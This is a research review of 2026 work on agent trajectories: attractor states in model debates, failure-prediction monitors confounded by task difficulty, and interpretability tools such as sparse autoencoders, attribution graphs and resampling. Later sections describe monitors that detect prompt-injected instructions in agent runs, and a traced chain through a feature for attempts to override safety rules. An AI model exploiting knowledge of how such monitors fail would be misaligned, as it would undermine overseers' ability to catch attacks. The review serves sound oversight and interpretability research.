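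The published sentences oscillate in wording, although Tacheny reports no oscillation. From the third version to the thirteenth, music "bridges" cultural divides in every odd-numbered version and "transcends" cultural boundaries in every even-numbered one. This alternation barely affects the embeddings because the meaning hardly changes, whereas edit distance is sensitive to wording. Whether a loop seems to settle or cycle can therefore depend on the measure used.

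### Conversations between models

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Models debated copies of themselves and other models. The researchers embedded each reply and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. In debates between copies, the models' replies began in a shared region and gradually moved to regions typical of each model. When the researchers repeated selected debates with different random seeds, the replies ended in similar regions. Replies from different models also moved to separate regions when neither copy had a side to defend.

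A separation score that Ko and Geiping report is much weaker evidence. The score is the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the first model's final replies. All eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and Ko and Geiping interpret any score above 1 as separation. However, the average squared distance between two groups equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so the score can never fall below 1. Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

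When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated its own copy. This may be partly because replies in the same conversation discuss the same points. Some changes in style are harder to explain this way. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners did this more when debating Haiku than when debating their own copies. A model's final region therefore depends on its partner's messages as well as on the model. Ko and Geiping could test how strongly a model returns to its region by inserting a few messages in another style halfway through a debate.

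Experiments like these can show how text tends to develop under a given prompt or with a given partner, which may be all that a supervisor needs. They cannot show how the model keeps track of its situation, because different internal processes can produce the same words. For example, two agents might always give up after three failed tests, one by carrying a running count forward in its activations and the other by looking back at every failure in its context. Their logs would be identical, but a researcher with access to the cache could tell them apart by removing the keys and values for the first failure and leaving everything after it unchanged. The agent that looks back would then run another test, while the agent that keeps a count would still give up.

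## Repeated runs of one task: what failure predictors detect

An operator who wants to stop doomed runs early can use a score that tends to be higher for runs that will fail, without knowing how the agent keeps track of its failures. Researchers usually grade such scores by AUROC, the chance that a random failed run has a higher score than a random successful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1.

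Several predictors published in 2026 do well on this measure. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of three small models at the last token of each action. In TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from recipes, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B reached 0.86 after one round. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three. The researchers then used probe scores to stop runs early, with thresholds chosen to let about 90% of otherwise successful runs finish. This saved up to 60% of the tokens. On completed traces, Cho and colleagues' state machines reached an AUROC of 0.94 for telecom customer service and 0.80 for SWE-agent.

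*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested features closer to system identification. It described the path of an agent's activations with 28 numbers, such as the size of the changes between steps and the ratio of net distance to total distance travelled. It compared these with 48 features of the model's token probabilities and with a plain average of the activation vectors at the end of each action. Over nine combinations of model and task type, the mean AUROC was 0.70 for the path features, 0.70 for the token probabilities and 0.76 for the average. The average beat the path features in eight of the nine combinations, although it ignores the order of the steps.

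None of these scores distinguishes a predictor that detects hard tasks from one that detects runs that are going wrong. Knowing that a task is hard can help an operator decide whether to attempt it, but an alarm during a run must be based on information about that run.

### How a predictor can score 0.90 without seeing a run

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by studying agents that attempted the same tasks several times. In its example, an agent makes ten attempts at each of two bugs in Django, a web framework. It fixes one bug nine times and the other once. A predictor with no access to the runs gives every attempt at the easier bug a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the harder one 0.9.

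The 20 runs include ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failure is on the harder bug and the success on the easier one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In one pair it is the other way round, and the predictor ranks them wrongly.
- In 18 pairs, both runs are attempts at the same bug, so their scores tie.

The AUROC is (81 + 18/2)/100, or 0.90. Within either task it is exactly 0.50, because all ten attempts have the same score.

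The general formula is

A(pooled) = w A(within) + (1 − w) A(cross)

where w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same model and the same task. A(within) is the AUROC over those pairs, and A(cross) is the AUROC over all the others. In the example, w is 0.18 and A(cross) is 81/82.

With more tasks, w shrinks towards zero. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the collections below. The last two come from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026). The last column shows how many combinations of model and task had both a success and a failure, since only these contribute to A(within).

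| Collection | Models | Runs | Tasks | Combinations with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | Three Llama-3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 926 |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1,741 |
| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 500 |
| Silva and colleagues (coding) | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 203 |
| Silva and colleagues (coding) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 174 |

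More than 99.93% of the pairs compared runs that differed in task or model. For Laguna, w was 0.00068, so raising A(within) from 0.5 to a perfect 1 while A(cross) stayed the same would raise the pooled score by only 0.0003. A pooled AUROC therefore gives almost no direct evidence about whether a predictor can distinguish two attempts at one task. In LiveClawBench, where pairs can differ in both task and model, the task mattered more than the model. A task's domain and difficulty rating alone gave a pooled score of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for the model's name.

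On SWE-agent, predicting whether an attempt would fail from the failure rate of the other attempts at the same task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.95. This is as high as the best published results, but it requires earlier attempts at the task. A predictor given only the bug report and the repository name scored 0.60. Task difficulty could therefore account for the published scores, but the 0.95 does not prove that it does. Testing this required scoring actual predictors separately within each task.

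### Comparing attempts at the same task

They trained predictors on features of the first few turns, such as message lengths, error messages, repetition and the words used. No task appeared in both the training and the test data. The SWE-agent results were as follows.

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

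On SWE-rebench, the within-task score stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through 20 turns, while the pooled score was 0.66 to 0.67. A predictor can learn what hard tasks have in common and recognise it in new ones, so keeping tasks out of the training data does not remove the effect of difficulty.

Monitors built by other groups did no better early on. EarlyEval, which is meant to make agent evaluations cheaper, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent acted. Its within-task AUROC was necessarily 0.50 at that point, 0.45 to 0.52 during the first five steps, and still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

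Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also rebuilt Cho and colleagues' predictor. Their version scored 0.81 on SWE-agent, close to the published 0.80. After one turn, it scored 0.51 within tasks. They did not repeat the customer service experiment behind the 0.94, so it is unknown how much of that score reflects task difficulty.

The rebuilt predictor also exposed a leak in a common test of early prediction. Testing at "25% of the run" requires the run's final length, which nobody knows while the agent is working. The predictor scored 0.63 at that point, but only 0.57 when given a similar number of turns chosen without knowing the final length. Predicting from final length alone scored 0.61.

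### Hidden-state probes on the same runs

Activations might contain signs of failure that do not yet appear in the agent's actions. To test this, the researchers replayed the exact tokens of the Laguna and Qwen3.6 runs and recorded activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, at four depths in the network. They trained a linear probe for each combination of turn and depth. The average within-task score was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen3.6. After correction for multiple tests, only one probe, which scored 0.551 on Qwen3.6, was significantly better than chance.

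A score near 0.5 could also mean that the experiment was too small to detect anything. The Laguna analysis had 142 tasks with both outcomes and a standard error of 0.0193. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true score of

0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 ≈ 0.554

The result therefore makes scores of about 0.554 or more unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a weak signal such as 0.53. It also applies only to a linear probe on one vector at a time. To fit the replays in memory, the researchers left out Laguna runs above 16,000 tokens. The median run in Silva and colleagues' full collection has 36,000 tokens, and these longer runs could behave differently.

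Probes could identify the repository from the activations almost perfectly and predict the length of the text so far with an R² of up to 0.98. Three simple measures of length gave a higher pooled AUROC than the best activation probe at every checkpoint, but scored only 0.50 within tasks, no better than chance. This could happen if hard tasks tend to have longer bug reports or files.

Silva and colleagues had trained probes on these runs to tell whether the program currently passes its tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83. When the probes had to predict the program's status 25 steps ahead, the AUROC for Laguna fell to about 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on another. These scores pool tasks, so they may partly reflect differences in task difficulty. They may also reflect progress through the run. Every task starts with a program that fails its tests, so a probe can gain accuracy just by detecting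 that the agent has not edited anything yet. The researchers' shuffled-label control does not rule out either explanation. A better test would compare attempts at one task, at the same turn and after the same number of edits.

### Why the TextCraft probes might still detect something

The 0.86 that Ruan and colleagues report after one round could largely reflect problem difficulty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) showed that activations can predict success before the model writes anything. On one set of coding problems, a probe on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 0.91, and a simple model based on the problem's wording scored 0.86. At that point the activations can only reflect the problem and how hard it is for the model. A probe applied one round later can use much of the same information.

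Two details suggest that this explanation may be incomplete. The WebShop score rose steeply between the first round and the third, although the task had not changed. However, the search results may have revealed how hard the task was, and some runs had ended by the third round, which changes the comparison. The agents were also small, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures are easier to predict in weaker agents. Ruan and colleagues ran each TextCraft task eight times and each WebShop task four times, so they could calculate within-task scores from their existing data, but they report none.

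The token savings could be real even if the probes detect only task difficulty. In the Django example, an operator who stops every attempt at the harder bug keeps nine of the ten successes. If all runs use the same number of tokens, this saves about half of them without any information about individual runs. A useful baseline would be to decide before the first round whether to attempt the task.

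### Later turns, weaker agents and different kinds of task

Signs of failure accumulate as a SWE-agent run continues. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed a fixed group of 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns, and the within-task score rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Because the group was fixed, short runs dropping out at later checkpoints cannot explain this rise.

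At ten turns, the score was 0.64 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.57 for the 405-billion-parameter one. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, stronger models also tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.66). The weakest model scored 0.83 and the two strongest 0.44 and 0.49. The individual LiveClawBench scores are imprecise because the benchmark has about three attempts per model and task, and an average of only 29 tasks per model with both successes and failures. Chance alone would typically shift a score by about 0.08.

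*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the kind of task matters too. Five models answered difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web, and reported their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Final confidence predicted failure well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, neither confidence nor any of four measures based on token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60.

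Their explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search for another, so confidence in the current line says little about the final answer. On BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. Agents switched less often on TerminalBench's command-line tasks, averaging 2.1 switches per run, and confidence halfway through a run was more informative, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that reading a web page has no lasting effect, whereas a command may change files that the agent then has to work with.

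The coding scores may reflect task difficulty as much as persistence. They pool all 89 tasks and are close to the pooled scores for SWE-agent, which were considerably smaller when computed within tasks. An agent that reports low confidence throughout a hard task and high confidence throughout an easy one would produce the same pattern. Measuring progress as a fraction of final length also risks the leak described above.

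Li and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty on BrowseComp by sorting one model's tasks into three groups by how many of eight attempts succeeded. Within these groups, confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.57 immediately before an agent's last switch and 0.74 to 0.82 five steps after it. This supports their account of research tasks, although an operator can't tell during a run which switch will be the last. They report no similar breakdown for coding.

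### How accurate an alarm must be

A false alarm can stop a run that would have succeeded, which is especially harmful on easy tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, and a monitor raises an alarm in half of the failing runs and a tenth of the successful ones. The monitor's within-task AUROC is 0.70, higher than that of any of the early monitors above. In 100 runs, it stops five that would have failed and nine that would have succeeded.

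Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this trade-off by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting the tasks solved. They compared stopping runs early with a policy that chooses which task to attempt next, based on the task's average token use and another model's success rate on it. With Qwen3.6 and a budget of 2 million tokens, the policy solved 162 of the 500 tasks, while attempting them in order solved 53. The averages for token use came from the same recorded runs, which gave the policy an advantage it would not have on new tasks.

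Adding a real monitor at turn five to this policy made no significant difference for Laguna. In simulations with monitors of varying accuracy, stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens. These thresholds depend on the tasks, the budget and the alternative policy, but early monitors have AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55, far below them.

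Li and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion on research tasks. They got higher accuracy, for a similar number of steps, by letting an agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low than by making it reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during the run.

### Earlier attempts to separate the task from the run

The closest precedent concerns mathematical reasoning without tools. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reconstructed a published probe that predicts from the first four tokens whether a solution will be correct. The data contained 256 solutions to each of 128 problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.85 when solutions to all problems were pooled, but 0.50, which is chance, among solutions to the same problem. A probe trained on differences between solutions to the same problem reached 0.56 after 32 tokens. The early signal was concentrated in three problems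 that the model rarely got wrong. In two of them, the failed solutions were much shorter than the successful ones, probably because the model had answered without reasoning.

Bulut also derives the decomposition formula and points out that w is zero when each problem has only one attempt. Mammen and colleagues ran each task only once, with the model always choosing the most likely token, so no reanalysis of their data could separate the effect of the task from that of the run.

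Other studies controlled for part of the problem. Mehtiyev and Assunção, as cited by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, studied 9,374 coding runs. Failed runs were longer than successful runs by the same agent, but often shorter when different agents attempted the same task. FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that restarts unpromising coding runs, is trained partly on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task. It also ignores alarms during the first 20 steps, which fits the finding that signs of failure appear late.

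*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) made 488 comparisons between runs of the same model on the same task. Successful runs stayed closer to the tool calls that successful runs of the task share, but the gap appeared only in the second half of the run. Restarting the one-third of runs that had strayed furthest by the midpoint raised their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. So a within-task signal can be useful once it has developed, even though this one was small on average.

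### When the outcome is not yet decided

A within-task score near 0.5 may mean that the predictor is missing information that the agent's state contains, or that the outcome still depends on what happens later. Suppose that after five turns, half of the attempts at a task have a 60% chance of success and the other half have a 40% chance. A predictor with perfect knowledge of these chances would score only 0.60, because random sampling in later turns still affects which attempts succeed. Ordinary repeated runs cannot show how close a predictor is to this limit, because each partial run has only one ending.

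A researcher could measure the limit by branching, which means saving the cache and the files at turn five of several attempts, continuing each one many times, and comparing the success rates. Bulut did something similar with two small models on mathematics problems, comparing continued partial solutions with fresh attempts that used the same total number of tokens. In all nine cases where the token totals matched exactly, continuing succeeded more often. A partial solution can therefore help even when a probe cannot predict its outcome. For agents, branching would also show whether two attempts differ in their chances of success at turn five.

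Repeated runs also provide no information about tasks that an agent always solves or always fails. In the five collections above, only 22% to 41% of model-task pairs had both successful and failed runs. Within those pairs, a difference between successful and failed runs may only reflect the different text the agent had read in each.

Failure prediction is therefore a poor test of a fitted dynamical model. A model could forecast an agent's next state accurately and still miss the outcome, because the outcome could depend on a few unpredictable words. It could also achieve a high pooled AUROC by assigning each task its own resting point, even if it got the changes in state during a run wrong. A more direct test is to give the model the state at turn five and the later tool results, and check whether it predicts how two attempts at the same task diverge.

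## Comparison with mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability start with a network's internal computation. They try to explain its behaviour by the features it represents and the circuits through which those features affect one another. A model fitted by system identification may predict how two attempts at a task will diverge without showing which computation makes them diverge.

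### Features, graphs, patches and lenses

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how the team at Anthropic first identifies features and then traces the circuits that connect them.

The usual tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). An ordinary autoencoder compresses a vector into a few numbers, but an SAE expands it into thousands and lets only a few differ from zero:

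x ≈ W f + b

Here f lists how active each feature is, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. In the studies below, SAEs have 16,384 or 32,768 features, of which about 20 to 128 are active at once. Researchers or another language model name each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

An *attribution graph* shows how the active features in one text affect one another and the output. The edge from feature A to feature B has the weight

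(activation of A) × (rate at which B changes as the residual stream moves in A's direction)

This estimate is reliable only for small changes. The graph also has error nodes for the part of the activations that the features miss.

*Activation patching* tests causes directly by copying activations from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes accordingly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a standard case in which replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum cleanly changes the answer from Paris to Rome.

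In July 2026, Anthropic added a readout called the Jacobian lens, which it describes in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A small change to an activation at layer ℓ changes the final-layer vectors of the same token and later ones. The lens averages these rates of change over positions and 1,000 texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

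The lens multiplies an activation by J(ℓ), then applies the model's usual conversion from vectors to word probabilities. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens reflects what an agent is disposed to say later, but averaging over t′ removes the timing. It could show that an agent is disposed to mention a failed test, but not whether the mention will come in the next word or much later. It also mostly covers concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are noisy in the first third of the layers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the lens identifies variables but reveals little about how the model computes them. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an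 older method that leaves out J did better at 33 of 34 layers. The two models in that test are tiny by current standards, so the result may not apply to large ones.

### From tokens to turns

Features for individual tokens are hard to use on long texts. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) therefore averaged the residual stream over each message and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the averages. When a model gave a wrong answer to a puzzle about digits, the per-token SAE's main features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE had a feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles.

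They also built attribution graphs with one set of nodes per message. In one 14-message conversation, a model went from refusing requests to complying, then to repeating itself. The graph for this conversation had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Automatic pruning left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, and the researchers then picked out a chain of features by hand. The chain runs from features for AI safety and nuclear weapons, through one for attempts to override safety rules, to one for repetitive text.

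Der and colleagues checked such edges by changing the source features in 300 other conversations and measuring the effect on the target features. The edges had the right sign almost every time, but their sizes matched the measured effects less well as conversations grew from two messages to six. An agent episode with 60 turns is far outside this range.

Another of their tests shows that a graph can be weak evidence of a cause. They gave a model twelve paragraphs of instructions and asked questions that each depended on one paragraph. A multiplication question raised the mathematics paragraph's share of attribution from 6.2% to 7.0%. The relevant paragraph's share rose for all eight questions, which is encouraging, but 7.0% is still less than the 8.3% that each paragraph would get if the attribution were even.

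### The same questions for both approaches

Suppose an episode has 100,000 tokens and 60 turns, each with one incoming message and one response. With Der and colleagues' settings of four layers and 128 active features, a graph with separate nodes for each token has 100,000 × 4 × 128, or about 51 million, nodes. A graph with separate nodes for each message has 120 × 4 × 128, or 61,440. If the edges are as dense as in the 14-message conversation, the first graph has about 500 trillion edges and the second has about 750 million.

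The Jacobian lens takes less compute. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* finds that running it while a model writes takes almost no compute if it tracks a small set of words. Someone must still interpret 100,000 readings per layer.

A fitted dynamical model needs only one vector per turn, so a 60-turn episode with 4,000 numbers per vector requires 240,000 numbers. A laptop can fit a linear rule to 40 summary variables in less than a second. Collecting enough episodes takes the most work, because the 59 transitions in one episode barely determine the rule's 1,600 coefficients and leave no data for testing. An attribution graph needs only one episode, but someone must first train the sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

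| | Fitted dynamical model | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | How a short state vector changes | Which features or components produce an output |
| Time span | A whole response or episode | Usually one output, though graphs by message cover short conversations |
| Confirmation | Forecasts of new episodes and of recovery from perturbations | The expected change in output after patching or removing a component |
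| Left unexplained | Forecast errors and whatever the state omits | Reconstruction errors and effects that small-change estimates miss |
| Cost for 100,000 tokens | 240,000 numbers, plus many similar episodes | 61,440 nodes by message or 51 million by token, plus trained SAEs |
| Typical error | Mistaking a persistent input for memory | Mistaking a correlated word for a concept |

Der and colleagues' ordinary SAE failed to reconstruct about 16% of the squared length of the activations, while Carson and Reisizadeh's switching model left 26% to 32% of the variance unexplained. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the SAE is given the vector it reconstructs, whereas the switching model has to forecast the next one.

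Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are labeled correctly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma and Liang, 2026) examined features that were more active in reasoning than in other text. Across 22 settings, inserting a few associated tokens into text without any reasoning also activated between 45% and 90% of these features.

### A web agent that invents buttons

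Aghzal and colleagues applied these tools to a real agent failure. Their agent, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, browsed live websites and received a list of available actions at each step. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something not on the list, often a search box the page did not have.

A linear probe predicted these errors before the agent wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction corrected 85% of the errors but made 7% of the valid actions invalid. An action counts as valid if it exists on the page, even if it isn't useful. At those rates, the share of invalid actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. The AUROC compares actions from different pages, so part of it may reflect how error-prone each page is, just as pooled scores for failed runs can reflect task difficulty.

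The direction also depended on formatting. When the researchers changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list, both the probe and the steering became much less effective. Attempts to find the responsible components did worse. The best combination of changes to attention and other components corrected only 8.9% of the errors, and a ready-made SAE yielded no clearly relevant features.

Patching posed a problem specific to agents, because a valid action and an invalid one usually come from different pages, tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matched pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list, but this produced an invented action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs were no longer comparable after a single step. The source of the agent's information also varied, because in half of the valid steps the agent had used the same page element before and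 could recover the element's name from the history when the researchers corrupted the list.

A coding agent in a sandbox would be easier to study than an agent on live websites, because a researcher can patch one of two identical copies and give both the same tool results.

### A planner whose mechanism is known

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how one recurrent network plays it. The network carries a hidden state of fixed size from move to move, which makes it a much simpler case than a transformer. On a 10 × 10 board, the hidden state has 96 channels with one number per square, or 9,600 numbers. (Memory cells of the same size also persist.)

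*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had already used probes to find a plan in the network's activations. Taufeeque and colleagues found that single channels hold it. In a "right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box to the right when the box is there. They call 59 of the channels *path channels*. The network builds its plan as follows:

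1. It marks the first squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend the paths by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase dead ends.
4. If two paths compete for a box, their channels suppress each other until one wins.

Interventions support this account. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. In 86% of cases, editing the channels for box movements made the agent switch to a move the researchers had chosen. After the researchers multiplied the path-extending kernels by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had been trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The account is incomplete because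 21 channels have no clear interpretation.

If a researcher kept the board fixed and let the network continue computing, its plan would probably settle, and fixed-point analysis of a fitted dynamical model would show a stable state. With two equally good paths, there might be two stable states and an unstable one between them, as in the one-unit network that stores a bit. In one such level, the network settled on the slightly stronger path within two moves. A researcher could use the fitted model to estimate how long such decisions take and how large a change to the network's state would reverse them. The model might also explain why the solve rate rises by 4.7% when the network gets extra time before its first move.

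The fitted model would probably have missed the kernels. A general linear rule for 9,600 numbers has 92 million coefficients, and principal component analysis would mix channels and squares together. The stable states would also differ from level to level, because each is a plan for a particular board. The kernels stay the same across levels, and the network applies them identically to every square. A researcher who knew this could fit one small rule to all squares, but would be using knowledge of the architecture, much as Lueckmann and colleagues used the zebrafish's wiring diagram.

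The network usually selects shorter paths, even though none of its path channels stores a path's length. Paths grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one tends to connect first. Someone who listed the channels without following them over time would miss this.

### Maps and plans in a language model agent

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for similar plans in GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grid mazes. Using the model's activations from just before it began to reason, a small neural network could identify the contents of a square with about 70% to 75% accuracy, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were imprecise, with the estimated positions of the agent and the goal off by a little under two squares on average on 15 × 15 grids.

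After reasoning, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%, but the next move became easier to predict. A second decoder, which predicted ten upcoming moves at once, got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. It got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time before reasoning, and less often after.

Arghal and colleagues compare these figures with random guessing among four directions, which would predict all five moves correctly 0.1% of the time. That baseline is too easy to beat. If the goal is up and to the right on an open grid, only two directions make progress, and guessing between them would predict all five moves about 3% of the time. Much of the decoded "plan" could therefore be the general direction of the goal.

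Patching gave weaker results than probing. The agent's moves changed only when the researchers patched all layers together, either at the tokens that show the grid or just before the move. Patching single layers at the positions they had probed had no effect. This would make sense if the model rereads the grid as it reasons and makes little use of the map that the probes decode. The agent also sees the whole grid at every move and does not need to remember a map, so the study cannot show whether one persists between turns.

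A researcher could use a dynamical model to study whether plans persist between moves. They could test whether the plan decoded at one move helps predict the plan at the next, after accounting for what the current grid already shows.

### Which sentences change the answer

Resampling can trace causes over longer stretches of text without using activations. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

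The model continued 100 times from just before each sentence, writing a replacement for it, and 100 times from just after it. The sentence's importance was measured by how far the two sets of final answers diverged, counting only replacements that clearly differed in meaning from the original. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that returned to an earlier step, mattered more than calculations.

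A simpler method, which stops the model after each sentence and prompts it for an answer, ranks calculations highest. But a calculation may only carry out an earlier plan, and removing it once changes little if the model would have done the same calculation a sentence later.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to each sentence and measured the effect on later ones. Both this method and resampling are reasonable ways to measure a sentence's influence, but their results correlated at only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling includes indirect effects and blocking attention is meant to isolate direct ones.

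Resampling takes a lot of compute, because the number of tokens it generates grows with the square of the text's length. Resampling an average solution in this study takes about 30 million tokens, and resampling a 100,000-token episode with sentences of the same length would take about 17 billion. Resampling once per turn would reduce this to about 300 million, though the harness would have to restore the files each time.

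The method could be a demanding test of switching models. Harrasse and colleagues found that one regime contained most of a model's sentences about managing uncertainty. If regimes govern what happens next, a sentence that switches the regime should change the final answers more than a sentence of the same type that doesn't.

### Causes and long-run behaviour

Supporters of circuit analysis can point to the 40 × 40 Sokoban level. The researchers knew which weights extend a plan, so they could change those weights to give the agent a new ability. They could not have identified those weights from a list of eigenvalues.

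Supporters of dynamical models can reply that someone can know every cause in a process without knowing where it leads. The logistic map's rule fits on one line, but a person has to run or analyse it to learn that it settles at 0.6. A transformer's weights completely specify its next step, but a supervisor can't tell from them whether an agent will recover from a misleading error message or still be affected by it 30 turns later.

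Fernando and Guitchounts want to combine the two approaches in what they call a "neuroscience of AI". They compare the search for circuits to an old idea in neuroscience, that a single cell might represent a single concept such as one's grandmother. Neuroscientists later made progress by following whole populations of cells over time, and Fernando and Guitchounts propose doing the same with the residual stream.

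Their own experiments used layers as time steps. They moved the activations for one sentence to various points in a plane and followed them through the remaining layers. Activations moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards the normal path, while those moved at layers 0 and 31 often ended up far away. But layer 31 is the last, so a change there has almost no time to fade. The researchers acknowledge that such large jumps may not show how a model responds to subtler changes.

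They also plotted each of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream against its own rate of change and found an average of 10.7 rotations across the layers. But almost any fluctuating quantity circles in such a plot, because it rises while its rate of change is positive and falls while the rate is negative. Shuffling the layers reduced the rotations to about zero, probably because it broke this link between values and rates. The rotations are therefore weak evidence of organised dynamics.

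*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) finds that the motion of activations from layer to layer does not fully determine what a network is computing, and adds information about where the activations are.

### Giving each feature its own decay rate

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a simple dynamical rule to interpretable features. Each feature j has a stored value h that combines its past with its current activation a:

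hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The model's activations are then reconstructed from the stored values, and each λ is trained to make this reconstruction accurate. The rule is a linear system with a diagonal matrix, so the λs are its eigenvalues. Most features were fast and often responded to particular words or parts of words. The slowest 1% tracked broader information, such as the subject of a text.

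Luo and colleagues tested the features on recorded agent runs in which a web page, email or tool result contained a malicious instruction. A small model, Gemma-2-2B, read the runs as an outside monitor. They trained probes on its activations at the end of the instruction to detect it, then applied them up to 350 tokens later. Probes using the fast features or ordinary SAEs fell towards chance performance, while those using the slow features performed better. Pushing the monitor's activations along directions built from slow features also made it more likely to report an attack.

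However, the stored values belong to the SAE, not the language model. A slow feature can retain a signal simply because the rule keeps a running average, which the ordinary SAEs lacked. The test would be fairer if they had one too. The steering experiment is better evidence that the directions affect the monitor, but Luo and colleagues note that it does not show any effect on the original agent.

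The λs may also reflect the text as much as the model's memory. In a preliminary experiment with ordinary SAEs, features faded faster on sentences joined from different documents than on natural text. A topic that continues in the text keeps activating its feature, so this is another case of a persistent input that looks like memory.

The timescales are short compared with an agent's episodes. Luo and colleagues cap λ at 0.999, so without new activation a stored value falls to half or less after 693 tokens. In an episode with 100,000 tokens and 60 turns, the average turn has 1,667 tokens, and at most 19% of the value would remain after a turn of that length. For long episodes, it would be better to average the activations over each message before extracting features, as Der and colleagues do, and then fit one λ per turn.

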